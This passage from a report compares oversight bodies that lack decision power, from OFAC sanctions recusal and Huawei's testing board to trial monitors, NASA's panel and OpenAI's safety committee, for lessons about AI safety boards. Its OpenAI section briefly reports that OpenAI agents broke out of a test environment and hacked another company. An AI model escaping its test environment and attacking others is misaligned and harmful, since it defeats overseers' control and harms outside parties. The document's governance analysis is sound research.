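| Tell Haddad to raise the price or cancel the contract | K.22 forbids attempts to influence Iran-related business decisions | Clearly forbidden |
| Lend the subsidiary $400,000 to keep the contract going | K.6 forbids financing an Iranian deal | Clearly forbidden |
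| Ask Haddad why the contract is losing money | K.22 allows the parent to receive reports but does not mention follow-up questions | Open |
| Order all subsidiaries to end any contract that has lost more than $250,000 | K.19 allows new policies unless they concern a particular Iranian deal or aim to help one | Open |
| Cut Haddad's bonus because of the subsidiary's results | The answers do not discuss managers' pay | Open |

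Whitlock cannot tell Haddad to cancel, even though that would reduce trade with Iran, because K.22 makes no exception for instructions to stop. If a parent could cancel the deals it disliked, it would also be choosing which ones went ahead.

Corliss could probably end all its subsidiaries' trade with Iran, because that would be a general rule. Mondaq's *Manufacturer Settles OFAC Charges for Violations of Iran Sanctions* describes a parent that, while General License H was in effect, ordered a newly acquired subsidiary to stop selling to Iran. OFAC objected to sales that continued after the order. Two of the subsidiary's senior managers had been reluctant to obey because they wanted to preserve their "credibility in local markets."

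Whitlock's question to Haddad is harder to judge. She may need the answer to estimate future losses for the accounts. But if she asks only about the Shiraz contract, Haddad will guess that head office wants to end it. She would be safer sending the same questionnaire about every loss-making contract in the group, whatever the country.

Whether the loss limit counts as an attempt to influence the Shiraz contract depends heavily on timing. It would be hard to call it one if Corliss had adopted the limit in 2014 and Haddad applied it himself. But if Whitlock drafts it the week after reading the report, and Shiraz is the only contract over the limit, the policy is effectively an instruction to cancel.

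Haddad's bonus raises a similar problem. Corliss may still manage the rest of the subsidiary, including paying Haddad to run it. If a standing formula ties his bonus to total profit, the Shiraz loss will reduce it without anyone at head office mentioning Iran. But if Whitlock reduces it herself because of Shiraz, she is putting pressure on him over an Iranian deal. This suggests that safety board members should have no say over the pay or promotion of staff whose work they read about.

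The Wiley Rein alert pointed out that OFAC also did not say in its answers what a parent should do with revenue its subsidiary earned in Iran, which mattered most when the subsidiary earned little elsewhere. A general loan from Corliss to its subsidiary raises the same difficulty with money moving the other way, since it would help the Kuwaiti business but could also help keep the Shiraz contract going.

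### What governs recusal today

The United States announced in May 2018 that it was leaving the Iran nuclear deal. OFAC revoked General License H on 27 June and gave companies until 4 November to wind down their business with Iran. OFAC keeps its old answers online only to show what was allowed while the sanctions relief lasted, and they did not have the force of law even then.

Foreign companies that Americans own or control are again barred from most trade with Iran, so a parent that reads about a subsidiary's current Iranian contract may be reading about a violation. Recusal now matters mainly to Americans who work for, or sit on the boards of, other foreign companies. Such a company may be free to deal with Iran in ways that its American directors are not.

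Sections 560.208 and 560.417 govern what those directors may do. OFAC based its advice on blanket recusal on the ban on facilitation, which is still in force, so its reasoning still holds. According to OFAC, the ban was already decades old in 2016 and matched those in its other programmes. CustomsMobile's *Facilitation; change of policies and procedures; referral of business opportunities offshore* reproduces a rule from another sanctions programme that also treats waiving approval for a specific contract as facilitation. The permission in K.22 to read reports now applies to less, because it concerned trade under a licence that no longer exists.

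More recent licences have not restored the old arrangement. National Law Review's *OFAC’s General License X and the Easing of Iran Energy Sanctions* (2026) describes a licence that temporarily opened the Iranian oil trade in June 2026 and was due to expire on 21 August. It covered both US and foreign persons, so Americans did not have to stay out of the deals it allowed. In October, OFAC's *General License GG* (2026) gave companies a month to end their dealings with one business group and left the other prohibitions in the Iran regulations in place.

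### Managers who took part

OFAC (2026) announced in February that an American citizen living abroad had agreed to pay $3,777,000 over work for four Syrian property companies. Between 2018 and 2021, this person sat on the companies' boards and held executive posts. The work included approving expenses, changing budgets, hiring and dismissing staff, and signing financial statements. OFAC treated the work as 20 apparent violations of the ban on exporting services to Syria. The United States had lifted most of its Syria sanctions by the time of the settlement, but they were in force during the work.

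Providing managerial services was enough in that case, so nobody had to prove that the manager had changed any particular property deal. The list includes reviewing financial statements as well as signing them, so reading a document can be part of a forbidden service if the reader then approves it. If Larkfield asked Farrow's board to sign off its safety reports, signing could mean that the board was approving the reports, not just reading them.

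Unicat, a Texas company, sells catalysts to refineries and steel mills. In July 2018 a manager sent the chief executive information about US sanctions and asked how to handle an Iranian order. The chief executive replied that Unicat's Dutch affiliate could take it and that the goods could travel from China. OFAC (2025) counted three sales through the affiliate as facilitation. The sales formed part of a $3,882,797 settlement covering 14 apparent violations involving Iran and Venezuela.

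OFAC also criticised Unicat's directors, who knew about the Iranian business by late 2018. One of them put it on the agenda for a board meeting that December, but the sales continued until February 2021. OFAC treated the board's failure to intervene as an aggravating factor.

Under K.22, a parent that intervened in a lawful Iranian deal broke the rules. At Unicat, where the deals were unlawful, the directors' failure to intervene counted against them. Anyone who reads such reports therefore has to judge whether the business in them is legal. A safety board's no-influence rule needs an exception for the same reason. If Farrow reads that Larkfield is about to break the law, the rule should let her report it, and the charter should name the person she must tell.

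A parent company can also fail by setting a rule without checking whether anyone follows it. In 2016, Rice Lake, a Wisconsin scale manufacturer, bought an Italian company that lawfully sold to an Iranian customer under General License H. After OFAC revoked the licence, Rice Lake emailed the Italian manager to say that such transactions were now prohibited. According to OFAC (2026), the email was in English and quoted the regulations with little further explanation.

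The Italian company stopped its direct sales, but its staff apparently did not understand that the ban also covered indirect ones. Between 2019 and 2021 they filled eight orders, worth about $121,527, from a distributor in the United Arab Emirates, knowing that the goods would go on to Iran. The Iranian customer's employees emailed them technical questions, with Iran in the signature block. Rice Lake learned of the sales from a tip in late 2021, investigated, reported them to OFAC, and paid $60,764.

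OFAC faulted Rice Lake for explaining the ban poorly and for apparently not doing enough to monitor compliance. Reports on individual sales might have exposed the problem two years earlier. So even a safety board that can influence only general policy needs to see particular cases to know whether the policy works.

### A sanctioned owner and an outside coordinator

In two other arrangements from the same period, the reports went to a government that could act on them. The first concerned Oleg Deripaska, a Russian industrialist. In April 2018 the Treasury imposed sanctions on him and on companies he controlled, including the energy and metals group En+ and the aluminium producer Rusal. In January 2019 it lifted the sanctions on En+ and Rusal, but not on Deripaska, after the two companies agreed to end his control.

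Deripaska cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent and could vote no more than 35 percent of the shares. Independent US persons voted a significant block of the remaining shares. He could nominate only four of En+'s twelve directors, and any dividends due to him had to go into a blocked account. Unlike a defence contractor's foreign parent under a proxy agreement, Deripaska kept some votes but could not collect his dividends.

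En+ and Rusal also agreed to continuing audits, certifications and reports to the Treasury. The Treasury could put the companies back on the sanctions list if the reports showed that Deripaska had regained control, but it did not run their smelters or power stations.

Limits on shares and board seats may not stop informal influence, since an owner can still telephone a loyal manager. Shareholders who appear independent may also be acting for the owner. In a later warning about sham transactions, OFAC said it had found many cases of sanctioned people using trusts, proxies and straw owners to hide that they still had an interest in property. Many members of Congress distrusted the En+ deal, and 57 senators voted to advance a resolution against it, three short of the 60 needed.

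The other arrangement placed an overseer inside the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE. In 2017 ZTE admitted to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. The US Commerce Department later found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and in April 2018 it cut ZTE off from American suppliers. To get the ban lifted, ZTE agreed in June to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, and replace its board and senior management. It also had to accept and pay for a special compliance coordinator for ten years.

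The Commerce Department chose the coordinator, a former US attorney named Roscoe Howard. He and his staff were to monitor ZTE's compliance with US export controls, which required access to its records and employees. He reported to both ZTE's leadership and the department, so managers could not hide a bad finding from the department.

The agreement described his job as coordinating, monitoring, assessing and reporting on compliance. It did not make him responsible for ZTE's commercial decisions, such as which customers to pursue or what to charge them. The government still decided whether to grant export licences. "Coordinating" is the least clear task, because someone who coordinates a compliance programme may end up helping to run it. A safety board that wanted to remain report-only would do better to leave that word out of its charter.

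Howard's reports mattered because the Commerce Department could use them to decide whether ZTE had broken its agreement. If it had, the department could bring back the ban on American supplies, which it had suspended for the ten-year period. The ban had stopped ZTE's main operations within weeks in the spring of 2018, so ZTE's managers had good reason to answer Howard's questions. A safety board set up by an AI company would have no comparable threat behind it.

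## Has oversight without decision power changed what organisations do?

Few overseers without decision power are backed by a threat like the one ZTE faced. Six kinds of overseer have left enough of a public record to examine: a British board that oversaw the testing of Huawei's equipment, the committees that monitor clinical trials, NASA's safety panel, the ethics board of the police-equipment company Axon, the inspectors general of US federal agencies, and the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions.

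These selected cases cannot show that oversight caused any change. Several are well documented only because something went wrong, and nobody can know how each organisation would have behaved without its overseer.

### Huawei's testing centre in Britain

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, supplied a large share of Britain's phone and broadband networks. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the British government, which was worried about the equipment's security. Huawei owns the centre, but its staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examine Huawei's products and source code and give their findings to the company, the network operators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

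In 2014 the government set up a board to oversee the centre. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reprints its terms of reference. The board checks that the centre is independent, competent and effective, and advises the National Security Adviser, who passes its annual report to senior ministers. It "should not get involved in the day-to-day operations" of the centre. Members work by consensus, but GCHQ, which chairs the board, has the final say if they disagree.

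One of Huawei's executive directors is deputy chair of the board. The managing director and communications director of its British subsidiary are also members, as is the head of the testing centre. Officials and network operators' representatives hold the other seats. An operator with a commercial conflict of interest must withdraw from the discussion.

The board sets the testing centre's objectives, and an NCSC official approves the testing programme on its behalf, but the board has no authority over how Huawei writes software or who buys it. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the board stressed that it had "no remit to direct or influence the purchasing decisions" of British operators. This is close to a no-influence rule, although any operator could read the published findings and buy from another supplier.

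Those findings were reassuring for several years. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had provided the required assurance that any risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 the board lowered its assurance to "limited" because of serious problems in Huawei's software engineering. It explained that it was judging whether the risks could be managed in the long term, and that British networks were not necessarily less secure than before.

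A year later the board reported "no material progress" on those problems and described new ones. The NCSC had limited confidence that Huawei knew what any given version of its software contained, which would make it hard to find the true cause of a fault. Huawei had made similar promises since 2012 without discernible improvement, so the board asked for evidence of sustained change across several versions of several products. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei replied that it took the concerns very seriously and had begun a company-wide programme to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion.

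The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) found limited progress and again gave only limited assurance. By the 2021 report, Huawei had made considerable progress on some specific defects, such as circuit boards with an outdated component. But the centre's work still indicated "no overall improvement" during 2020 in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security. Huawei therefore fixed faults that the testers could point to, but made much less change to the way of working that had produced them.

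All the board's members, including Huawei's executives, agreed to the 2019, 2020 and 2021 reports, none of which had a confidential annex. That makes it hard to dismiss the findings as an attack by a hostile government.

The HCSEC Oversight Board had less success with late deliveries, a simple administrative problem. Huawei was supposed to deliver hardware to the testers within 12 weeks and source code within 30 days. The accounting firm Ernst & Young, which audited the centre's independence every year, repeatedly found late deliveries. In 2020 Huawei missed the deadline for six of nine hardware requests. The board said it expected the process to improve but could accept small deviations that did not affect the centre's work.

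#### What the government did with the findings

In January 2020 the NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep "high risk vendors" out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit them to 35 percent of the rest of their 5G and full-fibre equipment. Operators were free to ignore this advice. The NCSC gave at least five reasons for treating Huawei as a high risk vendor. One was the poor quality of Huawei's engineering, for which the NCSC cited the board's 2018 and 2019 reports, which had given only limited assurance.

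The government went much further in July, when it decided to remove Huawei from the 5G network by 2027. The decision followed an NCSC review of new American sanctions, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*. The sanctions threatened to cut Huawei off from the technology it used to design and make its chips. In its analysis, the NCSC expected Huawei to turn to unfamiliar tools under great time pressure, which would probably worsen the quality problems the board had been reporting. The board had "no input" into the 2020 decisions, according to the foreword to that year's report.

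In October 2022 the government made the policy a legal duty. The UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* cites four years of the board's reports among its reasons, along with China's cyberattacks, the American sanctions and the danger of depending on a single supplier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued directive on Huawei exclusion from 5G networks in UK* summarises the accompanying direction to 35 operators, which set deadlines for removing the equipment. The last deadline, for 5G networks, was in 2027.

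The board's findings were thus ready when ministers wanted evidence, but the sanctions prompted the largest change. It is also hard to separate the board's influence from the NCSC's. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and the NCSC wrote the technical section of its reports, so the government would have known about the defects without the board. The board's main contribution was to put the defects on the public record with Huawei's agreement.

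Even publication of the Huawei watchdog's reports depended on ministers. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. Nearly two years after the 2021 report, no new one had been published, even though Huawei equipment was still in use.

### Committees that monitor clinical trials

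A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who follow the results of a clinical trial while it is running. They are independent of the trial's sponsor, the drug company or research institute responsible for it. A statistician gives them the results for each treatment group, including deaths and side effects. The sponsor normally does not see these results until the trial ends, because its staff might recruit different patients or judge symptoms differently if they knew which treatment was ahead.

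The committee that advises a clinical trial's sponsor often knows more than the sponsor does, which is unusual for an adviser. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2006, the committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides. At Larkfield, by contrast, Joan Petrie can open every file that her safety board reads, and others too.

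#### Stopping rules

The committee and the sponsor usually agree before the trial on how strong the evidence must be to justify stopping. They need a special rule because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. At the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to make a difference in a single check. If the committee checks the data five times at equal intervals and stops at the first apparent difference, that chance rises to about 14 percent.

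One common solution is the O'Brien-Fleming rule, published in 1979. It requires very strong evidence at early checks and less as results accumulate. The difference is measured in standard errors, which express how much a result typically varies by chance. With five equally spaced checks, the difference at check number k must exceed 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors.

| Check | Share of the data | Difference needed, in standard errors | Chance of a difference this large at that check if the drug does nothing |
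|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | about 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | about 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | about 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | about 1 in 24 |

The chance of a false alarm across all five checks stays at 5 percent. Committees often use a less demanding limit for harm than for benefit, because patients could die while the committee waits for near-certainty. They can also depart from the rule, for example if a drug that appears to prevent heart attacks is also causing strokes.

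#### Do sponsors follow the advice?

Sponsors have sometimes followed a committee's advice at great cost. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib, with about 15,000 patients, told the company that 82 people taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group, a difference that exceeded the limit set beforehand. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug almost at once, after spending roughly $800 million on it.

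A committee can also object to what a sponsor tells the public. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee was concerned that the company had used outdated figures. It couldn't order a correction, but it wrote to AstraZeneca and to a body the company could not ignore, the US government's infectious disease institute. The institute made the concern public within hours, and on 25 March AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76 percent.

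However, sponsors can close a trial without waiting for a committee's recommendation. The drug company Pharmacia closed a blood pressure drug trial with more than 16,000 patients two years early for commercial reasons. A committee can advise against such a closure but cannot prevent it.

There is no public register of committees' recommendations, so nobody knows precisely how often sponsors reject them. Trial statisticians generally consider outright rejection rare. The known cases are probably unrepresentative, because a company that follows the advice will often announce it, while a refusal may be recorded only in confidential minutes.

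Sponsors have strong reasons to comply. A company that kept giving patients a drug after learning it was killing them could expect lawsuits, and the FDA would examine the trial when deciding whether to approve the drug. Hospital ethics committees could also withdraw their permission. This makes it hard to tell how far sponsors comply because of the stopping rule and how far because they fear these consequences.

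### NASA's safety panel before and after Columbia

In January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test for the first crewed Apollo mission. Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's safety studies and operating plans and advise the agency's head. The panel could not stop a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes it as technically independent, although up to four of its nine members could be NASA employees and its support staff generally were.

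The panel did not always foresee danger. In the mid-1990s NASA transferred much of the work of running the space shuttle to a single contractor. The panel reviewed the change in November 1996 and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify greater risk. The investigators wrote that the panel's "passing grades proved temporary". The power to halt the transfer would have made no difference in 1996, because the panel saw no reason to object.

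The panel did later warn of safety trouble for the shuttles unless their budget rose, according to Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa*, which relays a New York Times story. NASA then removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants. Some of those removed thought the agency wanted to suppress their criticism, and Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral, was so upset that he resigned. NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger and more skilled people.

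In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

The investigators blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. The agency's safety offices relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, an arrangement congressional auditors had criticised as early as 1990. Safety staff had also kept silent about the foam when they should have challenged the managers. The investigators wanted an independent safety function with the authority to halt flight preparations or intervene after launch. They saw merit, with reservations, in an earlier proposal to give safety officials one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight.

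The strongest evidence in these cases against relying on reports alone comes from people who studied a fatal accident in detail and concluded that somebody responsible for safety should be able to say no. They were writing about safety staff inside NASA, though, not the advisory panel. They also doubted that a formal power would be enough. NASA had told them that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, and they found that this was not true in practice.

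#### The resignations and the new panel

In September 2003 all nine members of the panel and its two consultants resigned. According to FlightGlobal, they did so after the investigators and Congress criticised the panel's lack of influence. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote to NASA Administrator Sean O'Keefe that their departure would give him and Congress "freedom to revitalize the Panel" (quoted in NASA, *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign*, 2003).

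Members of NASA's safety panel gave different reasons for resigning. According to press reports summarised in *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003), one called it the honourable way to give O'Keefe a freer hand, while others complained that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough. NASA Watch (2003) reproduces a Houston Chronicle report in which one member, Art Zygielbaum, said NASA was doing little to correct safety flaws in how it ran the International Space Station.

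NASA soon appointed a new panel. In Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel*, O'Keefe said the panel could assign work to NASA's own engineering and safety centre, so members no longer had to rely solely on their own expertise. This also meant some of their technical help came from the agency they were overseeing.

Congress expanded the panel's reporting duties at the end of 2005 but gave it no power over launches. The U.S. Code's *Section 31101* requires the panel to report every year to both the Administrator and Congress. Its next report had to assess NASA's management and safety culture, and each annual report had to check whether the agency was carrying out the Columbia investigators' recommendations.

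NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* still limits the panel to advising the Administrator and Congress. In its 2025 annual report, the panel warned about how problems with NASA's workforce, budgets and purchasing affect one another. In *NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2025 Annual Report*, Taveau quotes the current Administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that such assessments "will make NASA better". Polite replies are easy to give, so this is weak evidence that the panel has become more influential.

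### Axon's ethics board and the armed drones

Axon sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police forces. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts on artificial intelligence, policing and civil liberties. Axon showed them products in development, and they could publish their conclusions, but the company decided what to build.

The arrangement appeared to work at first. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put facial recognition on its body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups than for others. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. The company gave up little in the short run, since it had no such product on the market.

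The board then spent more than a year considering whether a few police forces should test a drone armed with a Taser. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against the trial. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. This plan was much more ambitious than the trial the board had rejected, and the board had no chance to review it properly before the announcement. The board objected publicly the same day.

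On 5 June Smith said he was pausing the project. Nine board members announced the next day that they were resigning, though Smith already knew that some of them were leaving. People outside the company had also criticised the plan heavily, so we can't tell how much the resignations contributed to the pause. But the sequence does show that a company can disregard a vote within weeks and then retreat within days when the disagreement becomes public.

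The members got that retreat by giving up their access to Axon's plans. After they left, they could not review the drones if Smith revived the project, which he had paused without promising to abandon.

### Who counts the recommendations?

Huawei's board and NASA's panel can each cite a few large decisions as evidence of their influence. Inspectors general and Meta's Oversight Board issue so many recommendations that people keep running totals of the outcomes, but these totals are less informative than they look.

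#### US inspectors general

More than 70 US federal bodies have an inspector general, who audits the agency and investigates fraud and waste. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general a right to their agencies' records, which Congress strengthened in 2016 after some agencies withheld documents. The Act also forbids agencies to make their inspectors general responsible for running programmes, so an inspector can read the file on any grant but cannot approve or cancel the grant.

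Inspectors general report to the head of their agency and, at least twice a year, to Congress. For especially serious problems, an inspector general can send the agency head an urgent report, which the agency head must pass to Congress within seven days. The agency head may attach comments but cannot withhold the report.

Each inspector general's office keeps its own list of recommendations. The agency describes what it has done, and the office closes the recommendation if it accepts the evidence. A council of inspectors general collects many of these lists on a public website, Oversight.gov, where thousands of recommendations are open at any time.

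A large number of open recommendations does not mean that agencies reject most of them, because a recommendation stays open while an agency is carrying it out. Installing a new computer system, for example, may take five years. A closed recommendation may also not have been carried out as written, because the office may have accepted a different remedy or decided that events had made it irrelevant. In the total, a recommendation to correct a form counts the same as one to recover $50 million.

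Inspectors general can lose their jobs more easily than their legal powers suggest. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law required for each removal. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

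In February 2025 the administration also dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID. The day before, his office had warned that staff cuts and a freeze on aid had severely weakened its oversight of $8.2 billion in humanitarian funds. In October the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors' joint council, and Oversight.gov went offline for a time, so the public could not check the count. The count covered the administration's own agencies, and the administration controlled its funding.

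#### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post. The board began taking cases in October 2020, and Meta finances it through a separate trust. Meta has agreed to comply with the board's rulings on whether a particular post should stay up or come down, so the board has decision power over individual posts. Its recommendations about Meta's general policies are not binding, but Meta must answer them publicly, normally within 60 days.

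By the end of 2025 the board had made more than 300 policy recommendations, and it reported that Meta had carried out, or was carrying out, about three quarters of them. The board produces this figure itself, and Meta keeps a separate tally. The board's categories distinguish between changes it can confirm from published information and those for which it has only Meta's word.

The headline share includes partial and unfinished changes. It also gives every recommendation the same weight, however much it would affect the company. Meta accepted advice to translate its rules into Punjabi, which helped millions of people but did not threaten its business. Changing how it treats celebrities' posts might be far more expensive.

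The board has also had trouble getting complete information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its usual procedure. As at Axon, the company did not bring the most important question to its board, despite a good record on the questions it did bring.

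### Four conditions that may matter

The cases differ in who receives the overseer's reports, whether the public can read them, whether anyone set a threshold for action in advance, and whether members could pressure the organisation by leaving.

| Overseer | Recipient with power | Publication | Threshold fixed beforehand | Credible threat to resign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's British board | The government | Every year from 2015 to 2021 | No | Never tested |
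| Clinical trial committees | The sponsor, with regulators behind it | Usually only after the trial | Yes | Yes, but rarely needed |
| NASA's panel before 2003 | NASA's Administrator; Congress indirectly | Yes | No | Carried out only after the accident |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon's chief executive | Yes | No | Yes, and carried out |
| US inspectors general | Agency heads and Congress | Usually | No | Weak, since the president can dismiss them |
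| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Yes | No, though Meta has a deadline for replying | Never carried out by the whole board |

Reporting to a powerful body helps only if that body is willing to act. Congress heard Blomberg's warning ten months before the Columbia accident and did not ground the shuttle. The British government read two reports giving limited assurance before it capped Huawei's share, and it removed the company from 5G only after the American sanctions. Both governments had other aims that depended on continuing, such as finishing the space station or building a fast phone network. A developer's directors would be in a similar position if a safety board told them that a model they were counting on for next year's revenue was dangerous.

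Publishing a board's findings lets more people use them. British officials could cite the Huawei reports for years, and operators without a seat on the board could use them to plan their own protection. But public criticism alone did not improve Huawei's engineering much. Clinical trial committees are effective even though they keep almost everything secret, because the sponsor has already agreed on what would be bad enough to stop the trial.

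That agreement may be the most useful feature to copy. Pfizer could not easily argue in December 2006 that 31 extra deaths were tolerable, because it had accepted a limit before anyone knew the results. Huawei's board asked for "sustained evidence" of improvement without saying how many products would be enough, so the question came up again with each new report. But deaths are easier to count than most dangers of an AI model, and regulators and medical ethics also back trial committees, which may explain the committees' record as much as the thresholds do.

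Resignation is most useful as a threat, because an overseer can carry it out only once. It also works best when the organisation needs the members' reputation and they can leave together. The members of NASA's panel did resign together in 2003, but only after the accident, and their departure mainly cleared the way for a replacement. One member leaving quietly, as Kauderer did earlier, puts much less pressure on an organisation. Evaluators who work inside AI developers have a further reason to hesitate, because they would lose the access that lets them see what the company does next.

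## Which bodies oversee safety inside AI developers now, and what can they decide?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a safety committee that can halt a model release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has outside evaluators in its offices who can publish much of what they find but cannot stop anything. Trustees, advisory groups and boardroom observers also oversee these companies, but it is hard to tell from their titles what they can decide.

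### The committee that can halt a release at OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells AI models. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a public purpose written into its charter. It took this form in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plans and obtained commitments. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board, and the company's board has no authority over it.

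Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation before the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) considers the model. The SSC also oversees leadership's decisions.

Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee may require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model has met the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the Foundation and the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the committee "a critical decision maker".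 The committee therefore has a veto and, because it can require particular safety measures, part of the right to direct.

The limits of these powers are harder to determine because OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, notes that the company has also never explained what it counts as "safety and security". This uncertainty matters most before a model is ready for release. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, nobody had asked the committee to approve a release. The memorandum lets the committee review how OpenAI develops and deploys models, but the strongest measure it lists is halting a release. The contract probably determines whether the committee could have halted the tests.

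### Two observers who have power elsewhere

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Under the memorandum, he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about AI safety and security.

Like a start-up's board observer, Kolter has no vote at those meetings. But the model agreement for start-up observers lets a company withhold papers for several reasons, while the memorandum lists no exceptions. Kolter can also take what he learns back to a committee that can stop a release, so the company's directors have more reason to listen to him than to an observer who can only persuade them.

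Kolter's right to information covers only what reaches the company's directors. If managers keep a worrying test result from the directors, he would have to find it through the committee's wider power to review safety practices. Denise Farrow's board at Larkfield would have the same problem if its charter entitled it only to the directors' papers, which left out the appendix on Wren's cyberattack tests.

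In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second person to a similar pair of roles. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He helps decide whether the committee should halt a release, but has no vote when the company's directors discuss the same model.

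Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. In that job he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of OpenAI's competitors. This is a blanket recusal, like the one OFAC recommended to American directors of foreign companies. Christiano's recusal applies only to his government work and does not affect his vote on the SSC.

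### Two formal requests for delay

The best public evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

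This evidence shows that the committee's power is real, but not how well the committee uses it. In this account, Kolter does not say which models were delayed or why. Two formal requests might mean that OpenAI usually brings the committee models that are ready, or that the committee rarely objects. Kolter also said there was no pushback, but a company can easily agree to a short delay and might still resist a request that would cost it a great deal of money.

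The other delays matter more for a report-only board. The committee asked questions, the final review waited for the answers, and the release waited for the review. A board that can only ask questions may therefore still be able to delay a release. If Larkfield could not release Wren until the testers had answered Farrow's question about the older version, she could delay the release just by asking it. A charter can prevent this by stating that the release need not wait for an answer, but then the company may answer too late to matter. The SSC doesn't face this choice, because it has the power to delay a release anyway.

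### Staff, shared directors and a missing report

A committee with a veto still needs people to read the test results. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone specifically to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. The SSC's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

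The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore insist on more analysts if the committee is short of them.

Most of the people who would have to insist are also directors of the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards. Only Kolter and Christiano sit on the Foundation's board alone. This count is easy to check. The attorneys general had required a second such director within a year, and Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners, who oppose the arrangement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

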